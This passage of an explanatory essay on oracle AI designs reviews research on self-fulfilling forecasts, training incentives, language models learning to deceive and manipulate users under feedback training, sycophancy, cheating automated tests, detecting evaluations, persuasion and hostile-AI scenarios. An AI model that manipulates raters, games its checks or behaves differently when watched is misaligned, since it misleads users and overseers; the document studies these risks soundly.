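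### What a system gains and what training selects

In the discussion of the contest, Christiano had distinguished what an oracle would gain from which systems training would select, and he used the same distinction to answer Turner. Arguing about selection requires naming a training method and showing that it will find a system with the desired property.

The distinction affects both sides of the dispute. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof is about what an oracle gains, so it can't establish that a trained oracle is safe. But Turner's picture of a system looking for ways to attack its judge assumes that the system wants a good score, and training may not produce a system that does.

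When Wei Dai asked which training method he had in mind, Christiano suggested the usual one, which picks the parameters that would have predicted best on the data so far, counting only erased episodes. He doubted that the restriction to erased episodes was necessary. Without it, training compares parameters with a record that the published forecasts have already influenced. Parameters that would have announced 0% get no credit for the calmer driving that would have followed, because it never happened. The result is the same as when a forecaster keeps revising its number.

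Christiano accepted that this procedure ends at a self-fulfilling forecast and asked why that would be bad. A self-fulfilling forecast barely matters for petrol, but in the bank-run example the procedure could end at 90%. Christiano wanted to avoid powerful optimisation working against people, and by that standard the bank's failure would be an accident, not an attack. Erasures would prevent the accident too, which seems a good reason to keep them where the outcome is finely balanced.

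### Whether an oracle would care about the next question

Armstrong's design depends on the oracle having no interest in later episodes, which Trazzi thought was the design's biggest assumption. An intelligent oracle would understand that, after people switch it off, an almost identical copy will probably face a similar question. If it wants its copies to succeed, it still has a reason to escape.

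One reply to Trazzi made the same point Armstrong had made to his own reader, that people choose the system's goal and can limit it to the present answer. The system's way of reasoning also matters. An oracle that follows causal decision theory considers only what its own choice causes, so it wouldn't expect earlier copies to have acted to free it. An oracle that treats its choice as settling what all its copies do might expect them to have done so. One participant still couldn't see how the rule about switching off would give a trained system a goal limited to the present answer. The owners do the switching off, and nothing inside the system has to refer to it.

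In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, a participant called Ofer described a training method that would clearly produce the wrong kind of oracle. The method replaces all of a system's parameters with random ones whenever the system fails an episode, and otherwise leaves them alone. A system that succeeds half the time has a 0.1% chance of keeping its parameters through ten episodes, while one that succeeds 99% of the time, by using its answers to make later questions easy, has a 90% chance. The method therefore favours systems that influence later questions, even though it bases each decision on a single episode.

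Gradient descent works differently, as Wei Dai pointed out and Ofer agreed. If the oracle makes its answer a little worse to make next month easier, its loss this month rises, and the adjustment pushes against that behaviour. Christiano said that most commonly used algorithms are known to end up at least roughly optimising the reward within each episode. For an unfamiliar algorithm, he recommended asking whether the worrying property would make a system more likely to emerge from training.

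Evan Hubinger, who had entered the contest as evhub, agreed that this pressure exists but disagreed about its result. He argued that systems that care about the future might be easier for training to find. An agent that already plans several steps ahead within an episode would probably go on planning past the end of it, since the trainers invented that boundary. Wei Dai replied that a forecaster that gives one answer per episode has no steps to plan over, and that any habit of looking further ahead should shrink as training continues. He also thought inner alignment could fail in so many ways that solving the general problem would be better than blocking the failures one at a time. Rubi and Johannes later took a similar middle position, that an oracle treating each prediction separately is a plausible default but nobody can guarantee it.

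### Experiments on learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this question on very small learners. Their terms fit Christiano's distinction well. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and it is revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour more often than by chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

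In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. This adds a little over 0.25 to its expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from its error then. A learner that looks ahead would accept the larger error now whenever that variance is more than 0.25, but one that minimizes only its current error wouldn't.

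Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never made the prediction that lowered their current score but made later rounds easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often did make that prediction. The researchers had not changed the performance measure, and each learner still trained only on the current round, but the copying step favoured learners that had made their own later rounds easier.

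The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round and reduces the reward in the next by 1. The researchers wanted a learner that considers only the present round, so defecting passes the test. Simple learners passed, but those with population-based training often failed.

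Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each move from experience, failed even without copying. It cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. The learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its defections come straight after another defection, when the reward is −0.5, and most of its cooperation comes after cooperation, when the reward is 0. It therefore attributes the effect of its earlier move to the present one. An oracle that answers the same question every month could make a similar mistake if its training data included months that its own published answers had influenced.

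Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service, in which showing an article makes readers more interested in its subject and drives away people who dislike it. Over 20 runs, recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests changed faster and further. Some of that change comes from better predictions, but above 60% accuracy these recommenders also changed their readers more than equally accurate recommenders trained without it.

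The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefits of its actions go to another learner. In the two small tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying at every step it still appeared up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the news service.

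Erasures alone wouldn't prevent this kind of failure. They keep an oracle's answer from affecting the outcome that scores that answer, but last month's published forecast can still affect the outcome that scores this month's erased one. Suppose a company runs 20 versions of its petrol oracle in 20 cities and, each year, copies the version with the best record on erased forecasts. A version whose published forecasts happen to make drivers more predictable will have easier outcomes to forecast and a better record. A city that renews its contract with the most accurate supplier each year is selecting in the same way, but more slowly. Moving the versions between cities every month might help, but the news service case suggests that nobody should rely on it.

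The researchers built these toy problems to contain the incentive, so they can't show how often it would matter in a large system. They do show that gradient descent on one episode at a time can behave as intended, and that adding a seemingly harmless layer around it can undo this.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a self

Building a predictor that doesn't know it exists might not avoid these problems. John Maxwell argues in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* that such a predictor could still make self-fulfilling forecasts, and describes three ways this might happen.

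The program might believe in a very reliable predictor without understanding how that predictor works. Suppose it writes a story about next month and keeps revising whatever seems implausible. In the story, a famous forecaster who is always right announces a 20% chance of a shortage, and drivers' reactions raise the chance to 22%. The forecast is now wrong, which seems implausible, so the program keeps changing the announcement until it reaches 25%, where it matches the resulting chance. The forecaster may be the program itself, another machine, or one that the program expects somebody to build, and the program needn't know which.

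A second route is simulation. If a predictor models a predictor like itself in detail, that model contains another model, and so on until some copy runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it predicts what happens when no forecast appears. Each copy above that predicts the effect of the forecast from the copy below it, so each forecast is a step closer to 25% than the last.

The third is repetition, as when the founder kept asking about her company's chances. Two predictors with no information about themselves could drift this way together if each one's data includes the other's past answers.

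When a reader asked for the first argument in more detail, Maxwell found it weaker than he had thought. Revising a story's forecast to fit its events may make those events less plausible, so improving a story step by step needn't produce a self-fulfilling forecast. He still expected a thorough search to end at one, because stories with self-fulfilling forecasts are among the most plausible. He suggested that a search might do this by keeping a million candidate stories and discarding the unlikely ones. In the bank-run example, the program would discard the stories in which the famous forecaster turns out to be wrong, leaving only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%.

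Maxwell's remedy is to ask for a prediction on the condition that people ignore it and take no action, and perhaps that they ignore every other powerful predictor too. Erasures sometimes make the first part of that condition true, but they don't make people ignore other predictors.

### Where the oracle thinks its labels come from

Wei Dai listed other problems that would remain even if training produced an oracle whose only goal was to match its labels. One is that no system can model a person exactly, yet many of the best contest entries ask an oracle to predict what people would write. The oracle might approximate the person with a simpler agent that writes similarly but has different aims. Its errors would then be systematic, and hard to notice in text that sounds right. Training would reduce the differences the judge can measure, which may not include the ones that matter.

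The other problem is that an oracle might expect somebody to take control of its labels. The hostile AI in the bucket chain was one candidate. The oracle might also come to believe, perhaps for good reasons, that its world is a simulation. The people or aliens running it could leave everything normal until a certain date and then change the label to whatever they like. Every label so far fits this theory exactly as well as it fits the ordinary one, so no amount of past training can rule it out.

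How much harm this does depends on the form of the answer. If the oracle gives the theory a probability of 1% and expects the simulators to make the label 1, its petrol forecast rises from 20% to 20.8%, which hardly matters. The harm is greater if the question calls for a page of text and the judge gives credit only for an exact match. If the ordinary world could produce 1,000 different pages, all equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.1%. The one page that the simulators would choose has a probability of 1%, so the oracle does best by printing it. Giving partial credit for similar pages would reduce the danger, because an honest page would earn some credit whenever the ordinary world produced a similar one. For long answers, the safety of the design therefore depends partly on the formula the judge uses to compare two texts.

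## Whether the designs apply to language models

A chatbot is the closest thing to an oracle that most people have used. It runs on a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers did not build language models as counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracles, but some stages of the models' training come close to meeting the conditions that Armstrong and O'Rourke set.

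The table shows whether the main kinds of training meet two of those conditions: no reader can influence the score, and the judge is automatic.

| Kind of training | What decides the score | Can a reader's reaction change the score? | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting existing text | The next token in the text | Only if earlier models influenced the text | Imitating those models |
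| Imitating answers that people write | A person's own answer | Not if she writes it before seeing the model's | Copying people's mistakes |
| Ratings from readers | The reader's opinion | Yes | Flattering or misleading the reader |
| Ratings from another model | That model's opinion | No, but the judge itself reads the answer | Persuading the judge |
| Automatic checks | Tests or a proof checker | No | Cheating the check |
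| Resolved forecasts | The recorded outcome | Not until somebody publishes the forecasts | Learning from outcomes the forecasts influenced |

### Text that already exists

The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. At each point in a document, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the token that did come next. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving its true probabilities. It also eases the problem in the earlier example, where a judge gave credit only for an exact copy of a page and the oracle therefore printed a page that was only 1% likely. A model that picks tokens at random according to its true probabilities would print that page about 1% of the time.

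Pretraining meets the counterfactual conditions well. The documents already exist, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next in them. Nobody reads the predictions, and the judge only looks up a probability. But erasures randomly sample the questions people ask, while internet text is older than those questions and mostly about other things. Christiano's guarantee that a system can't behave well in training and badly in use therefore doesn't cover a pretrained model.

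The exception is text that earlier models wrote or influenced. Suppose a chatbot tells drivers that the chance of a petrol shortage is 20%, and their reactions raise it to 22%. The next chatbot then learns from newspaper reports of the shortages. Neither chatbot gained anything by influencing drivers, but the second one's training text contains people's reactions to the first. If the two models are similar, this is almost the same as a model learning from the effects of its own answers. It becomes more common as people publish more chatbot text.

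Developers could try to remove AI-written text from the collection. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes three problems with this. If any AI-written text remains, the model can't learn the rule that such text never appears. Developers also can't control which rule a model infers from a filtered collection. And a hostile AI could get people to write what it wanted, so a filter that kept only human text would not remove its message.

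### Ratings from people who read the answers

A pretrained model can continue a text but isn't yet a helpful assistant. To make it one, developers commonly have people rate its answers and then adjust it towards the kinds of answer that got high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people who read the answers now also judge them, and erasures can't help, because nobody can rate an answer they haven't read. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that this training explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them.

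Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those votes, collected votes on the new version, and repeated the process. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

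| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and will enjoy it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
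| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations from such a system would have a 13% chance of seeing none with these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change.

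Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about its bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

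The experiment's weak point is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues accept that some of the feedback is unrealistic, especially in the advice setting, but point out that only a small minority of real users would have to behave this way. They also think paid raters are harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

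A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that was keeping flattery in check. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The episode shows that a large developer can release a model with this fault by accident, but not how much the votes contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

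People can take part in training without judging what they read, as the official who ordered fuel did in Christiano's scheme. For chatbots, they can do this by writing example answers from scratch. This takes more work than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the system learns to do only as well as the people it imitates.

### How persuasive language models have become

An incentive to manipulate readers is dangerous only if the system can manipulate them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities measured this ability in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

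In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid £30 an hour for about eight hours of preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw what it would have written in their place, and tried again to persuade people.

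| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | Lead of the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

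The last two rows compare each persuader with the AI in the same experiment, where the AI shifted agreement by about 14 points. The other rows use the AI's average over three experiments, about 13 points. The researchers estimated individual results for 275 people, and none was reliably better than the AI.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

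The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it gave more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, and about 12 when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether readers felt lied to, so people who rely on a chatbot's answers can't count on their own sense of whether it is being honest.

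These models were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure their ability to do so, not whether they would manipulate anyone unprompted. The harm is also much less than that of the escape output, which has to persuade its reader to do one particular thing that the reader is on guard against. But Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case assumption looks less remote now that AI text persuades people more than a champion debater's does.

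### Automatic checks and the security of the judge

For programming and mathematics, developers can compute the reward without human readers. The model writes a program or a proof, a computer runs tests or checks each step, and the result determines the reward. This is close to a counterfactual oracle's erased episodes. Developers can run a great many such episodes because nobody is waiting for the answers. People read the answers the model gives after training, when their reactions can't affect its reward.

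The separation weakens the protection. Because no random draw decides which answers people read, a language model might be able to tell a training exercise from a real request. *Safety from Honesty* lists studies in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. A developer could restore some of the lost protection by picking some real requests at random, hiding the answers from people and checking them automatically.

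The bigger weakness is that an answer may be able to interfere with its judge. A petrol forecast is only a number and can hardly do this, but a program runs on a computer, often the same one that runs the tests, and may be able to change or detect the tests. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to pass tests without solving the problem, for example by making the program stop before the tests ran.

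Training can make a rare cheat common. Suppose that out of every 100 attempts a model makes at a task, 99 are honest and pass 5% of the time, and one is a cheat that passes 60% of the time. On average, about five honest attempts and 0.6 cheats earn a reward, so cheats are 1% of all attempts but 11% of the rewarded ones. Training reinforces the rewarded attempts, so the model comes to cheat more often. The advantage of cheating grows with the difficulty of the task, as it did for the escape output.

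If the judge is another language model, the answer can influence it much as it would influence a person. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model used to filter out harmful conversations detected open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler forms of steering. Such a judge is automatic, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition requires, but it lacks the security the condition was meant to provide.

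### How much an answer can carry

A language model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits per token. That is more than three times the five bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. An answer of 650 tokens, roughly 500 words, can carry up to about 11,000 bits.

| Output | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no classifier | 1 bit |
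| A choice from 32 listed answers | 5 bits |
| One token | 17 bits |
| A 55-word message (about 73 tokens) | 1,200 bits |
| A 294-word message (about 390 tokens) | 6,500 bits |
| A 650-token answer | 11,000 bits |

These are upper limits, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. But even if only two tokens read naturally at each step, a 650-token answer would carry 650 bits.

In the persuasion experiments, the restricted AI's replies averaged 55 words, 81% fewer than the unrestricted AI's 294. Hackenburg and colleagues also made the restricted AI wait about as long as a debater took to reply, so they can't separate the effects of length and delay. Together, the restrictions reduced the AI's effect on opinion by about 30%. The restricted AI was therefore somewhat safer, but it was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test replies as narrow as a choice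 from a list.

A language model is easy to turn into a low-bandwidth oracle. The software can set the probability of every token to zero except those that begin an entry on the list of allowed answers, so the model has to pick one. Companies already use models this way to sort messages into folders or to decide whether a post breaks the rules. A choice among ten folders carries 3.3 bits per message. The design works as intended as long as somebody has checked what happens if every message goes in the wrong folder.

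Many recent models complicate this by writing out long reasoning before they answer. If people read the reasoning, they receive thousands of bits again, however short the list of permitted answers. If they don't, they may miss errors in it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule suggests a compromise in which the reward is settled before anybody reads the reasoning, so that the model can't increase its reward by influencing readers.

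### How chats, memory and tools break the episode

A conversation doesn't fit the single-answer episode that both designs depend on, because the first answer shapes the user's next question. When users rate a chat as a whole, or only its last message, training gives the early messages credit for what they made the user do later. In the advice setting, the user acted on the model's advice and came back with a report, which affected the rating. The model could therefore raise its score by changing what she did between messages.

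The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable for the harmful behaviour to increase much beyond its level with one or two turns. They attribute this to their method and expect the behaviour to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve.

Many chatbots save notes about a user and use them weeks later, so one conversation can affect another. If users' ratings train the system, an answer in January that makes somebody more dependent on the chatbot can get better ratings in March. Ordinary gradient descent on separate conversations wouldn't reward the January answer for this, but any method that scores a user's satisfaction over months would. Williams and colleagues warn that feedback and memory together could let a user, perhaps by accident, teach a model harmful behaviour that appears only with that user.

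A language model with tools is no longer restricted to answering questions. If it can search the web, send email and run programs, it can act on the world before anyone reads its reply. The argument that an oracle can gain only through its readers then no longer applies. Limiting the number of bits in its answer doesn't limit its influence either, because a short reply such as "done" may follow a thousand actions. Switching the system off before people read the answer doesn't prevent harm it caused while working.

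A chatbot that answers one question, without memory or tools, is still recognisably an oracle, but adding them makes it closer to Bostrom's genie, which carries out commands.

### Forecasting models

The existing systems most similar to the counterfactual oracle are language models trained to forecast. Developers ask the model for probabilities on questions about events that happened after its training text ends, such as an election or a company's results. A program compares each forecast with the recorded outcome and rewards the model according to a proper scoring rule.

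When a question has already been resolved, a model's forecast can't influence the outcome. This gives the same protection as an erasure and is much faster. A developer can score a model's answers to 1,000 such questions in an afternoon, without hiding an answer from anyone who wanted it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* mentions an early example from 2022, in which GPT-2-style models forecast world events clearly worse than groups of human experts.

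The main practical difficulty is leakage. If a search tool returns an article from after the event, or if the wording of a question hints at the result, the model can earn a high score without learning to forecast. This is another way of beating the judge that a model can learn without bad intentions.

Publishing the forecasts changes the situation. Suppose a forecasting company adds each month's petrol outcomes to its training data, and that in half of the months drivers read its forecast. The chance of a shortage is still 20% when nobody reads a forecast and 0.1 + 0.6p when drivers read a forecast of p. A model that learns from both kinds of month without distinguishing them settles where

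p = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.6p),

which gives 21.4%. The chance of a shortage is then 22.9% when people read the forecast and 20% when they don't, so the forecast is wrong in both cases. The errors here are small, but in the bank-run example the same loop could draw the forecasts towards 10% or 90%.

Armstrong's marker, which records whether people saw each forecast, would let the model tell the two kinds of month apart. The company could also withhold a random sample of its forecasts and train only on those. If it makes 10,000 forecasts a month, withholding 1% would deprive customers of 100 and give the company 100 scores unaffected by publication. This is the counterfactual oracle as originally proposed, and a forecasting company could adopt it with little sacrifice. The method matters most for prices, elections and bank runs, which forecasts can influence, and hardly at all for the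 weather.

### Asking a predictor for useful text

Developers ask language models for much more than forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of the output of a "camera", meaning the process that collects text from the world. To predict well, the model needs some internal picture of the world that produced the text. It treats the prompt as an observation, infers which worlds would be likely to contain that text, and continues it accordingly. If a user describes a researcher starting a project and asks for her notes from a year later, the model has to predict what she did in between.

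The prompt conditions the model only on what the camera shows, which limits what people can ask for. The report describes a test in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, was given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution, presumably because an article with that title would continue that way. When the heading presented the text as a technical report by ARC, a research organisation that works on the problem, the model wrote confidently that it was presenting a full solution. It was imitating a more promising author, but the text still contained no solution.

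In July 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, people discussed online what could go wrong if they asked GPT-N, an imagined successor that could write as well as a team of experts, for an Alignment Forum post. This was Wei Dai's plan in *Contest*, with a language model in place of the counterfactual oracle. One participant gave an existing model the first sentence of such a post. The model wrote that the post would be an objective survey of ways to examine AI systems, but then defined artificial intelligence instead.

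Others worried about a model that could do better. One suggested that GPT-N might write about the danger of extremely persuasive AI arguments and include one as an illustration. Another imagined that it had learned to write exactly as people do except when the prompt came from someone trying to automate safety research, which tests on other prompts wouldn't reveal. A third thought that readers would drift towards whatever was easiest for the model to predict, whether or not it was true. Participants also disagreed about flattery. One expected GPT-N to become an expert crowd-pleaser, and another replied that GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so this would happen only if somebody trained the model on approval. Developers later trained models on approval, and the evidence from GPT-4o and from Williams and colleagues fits the reply.

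Another risk is that the most likely author of the text is an AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended it with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." This is weak evidence, because its developers had already adjusted the model after pretraining, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. A stronger argument is that, as AI improves, asking a model for exceptionally good research makes it more likely to predict what an AI would write, including an AI trying to mislead its readers. Similarly, anyone who saw a record of an exceptionally good chess game in 1990 would have assumed that two people had played it, but by 2022 they would have assumed a computer had.

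Most of the proposed remedies change the question people ask the model. They could describe a world in which AI research had stalled, for instance because a disaster had destroyed computer chip factories, and ask what safety researchers wrote there. They could ask only for work that a group of very able people could do in about five years. They could also split a task into modest parts and request each one separately. They shouldn't feed each answer into the next question, because a year's research that appears overnight looks even more like the work of an AI.

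It is also hard to ask a language model about the future. GPT-3.5 often judged a news article fake when it was dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date. It rejected one article when dated 2050 but accepted it when dated 2100. If asked for a forum post from 2050, such a model will probably write what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2050. Developers could try to fix this by training a model on documents in date order, or by attaching a date and web address to every document. A model that really predicted the future would be more useful, but also more exposed to influence from future AI systems.

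All of this assumes that a chatbot is still a predictor after its later training, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats as uncertain. Training on ratings may only make the model continue a particular kind of text, such as the replies of a helpful assistant, or it may turn the predictor into something that pursues high ratings. The remedies above work only in the first case.

### Whether a predictor would find self-fulfilling answers anyway

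Some people think that pretraining already solves the problem the counterfactual oracle was meant to solve. In their view, training encourages self-fulfilling predictions only if developers read a prediction, act on it and then adjust the model according to whether it came true. Developers can avoid this by never training on a prediction that anyone read before the outcome was known. Training then never rewards the model for influencing its readers, so developers need no random draw or special reward.

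Others reply that a capable enough model could work out from general knowledge that some predictions make themselves true, even if it never saw this in training. One person imagined a model completing a text that considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over and filled the solar system with copies of one completion, chosen because reading it would turn the model hostile. That completion would then be by far the most common, so the model writes it, becomes hostile and makes the prediction true. A critic found this far-fetched and was more worried about AI systems that act for themselves.

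The two sides partly answer different questions. The first is right that pretraining doesn't reward a model for influencing its readers. But pretraining doesn't penalize a model for taking that influence into account either, because the training text contains no cases in which the model's own prediction was or could have been published. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the text does include writing by people who think about the effects of their own forecasts. A model that has learned to write like a central banker may have learned to reason about how markets will react to her announcement.

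The report's example is a model that predicts a share price a year ahead for people who will trade on its answer. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. The model could look for a prediction that would still be correct after people had read it, and the most reliable of these would lead to stable, easily predicted worlds. Those worlds need not be good, since people are easier to predict when they are dead. Readers would presumably reject a clearly terrible forecast, so the model would have a reason to prefer futures that look good to them, whether or not they are good.

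A prompt can imitate the counterfactual oracle. People commit to ignoring the model's answer whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, then ask the model what happens in a case where that number came up. Because the number really does come up from time to time, the prompt describes a realistic situation. The model might still suspect that somebody tampered with the generator, and this suspicion grows as the number's expected frequency falls. Suppose the model thinks there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a hostile AI controls the generator and always makes it produce that number. If a fair generator produces the number one time in ten, then when it comes up, the chance that the AI was responsible is 0.1%. If a fair generator produces it one time in 1,000, the chance is 9%.

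Other predictors could also forecast this model's answer, and people might act on those forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore doubts that ignoring one model's output is enough, and prefers asking about worlds where powerful AI does not exist and never has. The answer would be safer, but it would describe a world less like the one its readers live in.

Developers could check which view fits a given model by asking it the same question twice, saying once that nobody will read the forecast and once that all drivers will. In the petrol example, a model that answers 20% both times is not accounting for the forecast's effect on its readers. If the answer changes to 25% when the model is told that all drivers will read it, the model is giving the self-fulfilling forecast. If it changes to 0%, the model is giving the answer that would score best under squared error. The test would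 be less informative if the model could tell it was being tested.

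## Newer predictors that keep the reader but remove the choice of answer

A counterfactual oracle can't predict what will happen once people have read its answer. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 are meant to do so without letting the predictor choose which self-fulfilling forecast to give. In one design, several predictors compete with each other. In another, a fixed rule turns the predictor's estimates into a range. In the third, separate code that people can inspect makes the choice.

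### Predictors that compete with each other

Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers patients who have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast is accurate for them. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care and a risk of 90%. A predictor that minimises its squared error reports exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care, so nine in ten of these patients die.

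The hospital could instead ask for one forecast with extra care and another without it. Neither forecast can then change the outcome it describes, because the hospital's action is part of the question. But the predictor can still influence which action the hospital takes. If it answers honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that extra care raises the risk to 95%, the hospital doesn't provide the care, so the claim is never tested, and the expected error is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

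Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if people always take the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that doesn't favour some outcomes over others) can solve this problem with a single predictor. An asymmetric rule would need a full statement of what people want, and oracles were attractive because they avoided the need for one.

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and score each one against the others. The score of predictor i is

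Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − the average of s(pⱼ) over the other predictors,

where pᵢ is its forecast for the action the hospital actually takes and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, such as reversed squared error. The scores always add up to zero. If the hospital picks an action with a less predictable outcome, every predictor's ordinary score falls by the same amount, so none of them gains by steering the hospital towards a predictable one. With two predictors and squared error, the one whose forecast is closer to the truth wins.

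When the predictors disagree, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose both predictors claim that extra care leads to a 95% risk. Each scores zero. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital relies on that figure and provides the care, and the honest predictor wins by 0.75², or about 0.56.

The rule also works against exaggerated promises. Suppose both predictors claim that a useless drug cuts the risk to 5%, when the risk stays at 90%. One of them can report 90% without changing the hospital's decision, because the hospital still relies on the other's 5%. The honest predictor then wins by 0.85², or about 0.72. In both cases, at least one predictor can gain by abandoning a shared lie that changes the decision.

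Hudson proves this in general for equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium people take the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this zero-sum kind can achieve the result, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

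The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes. A predictor gains nothing by giving a deliberately false forecast for such an action, but it also loses nothing if the distortion is small. A large distortion is risky, because a rival can slightly overstate how good the neglected action is, so that people take it, and still be more accurate. People who want reliable forecasts for several actions can choose at random among the ones they find acceptable, which gives predictors a reason to forecast each of those accurately. An earlier method, from 2011, required giving every action some chance of being chosen, including disastrous ones.

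Another rule in the paper rewards honesty about every action by always choosing an action the predictors disagree about. It works only if every predictor knows the exact probabilities. With even slight errors, they would disagree about every action, and the choice would be more or less random.

The list of actions also has to be detailed enough that the predictor can't influence choices the list leaves open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant without saying what she would order. The predictor could still influence her choice of dish, for instance by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal, so that she orders something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list very long. People can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

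The dam engineers could easily use this design by listing their repair plans and asking for the chance of failure under each. Petrol forecasts are harder, because thousands of drivers decide for themselves what to do. Officials could treat each forecast they might publish as an action. Honest predictors would put the chance of a shortage at 20% if officials publish nothing, 25% if they publish 25%, and 10% if they publish 0%. The officials would then have to choose between publishing 25%, which is accurate, and 0%, which is too low but would reassure drivers and make a shortage less likely.

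### Testing the competition

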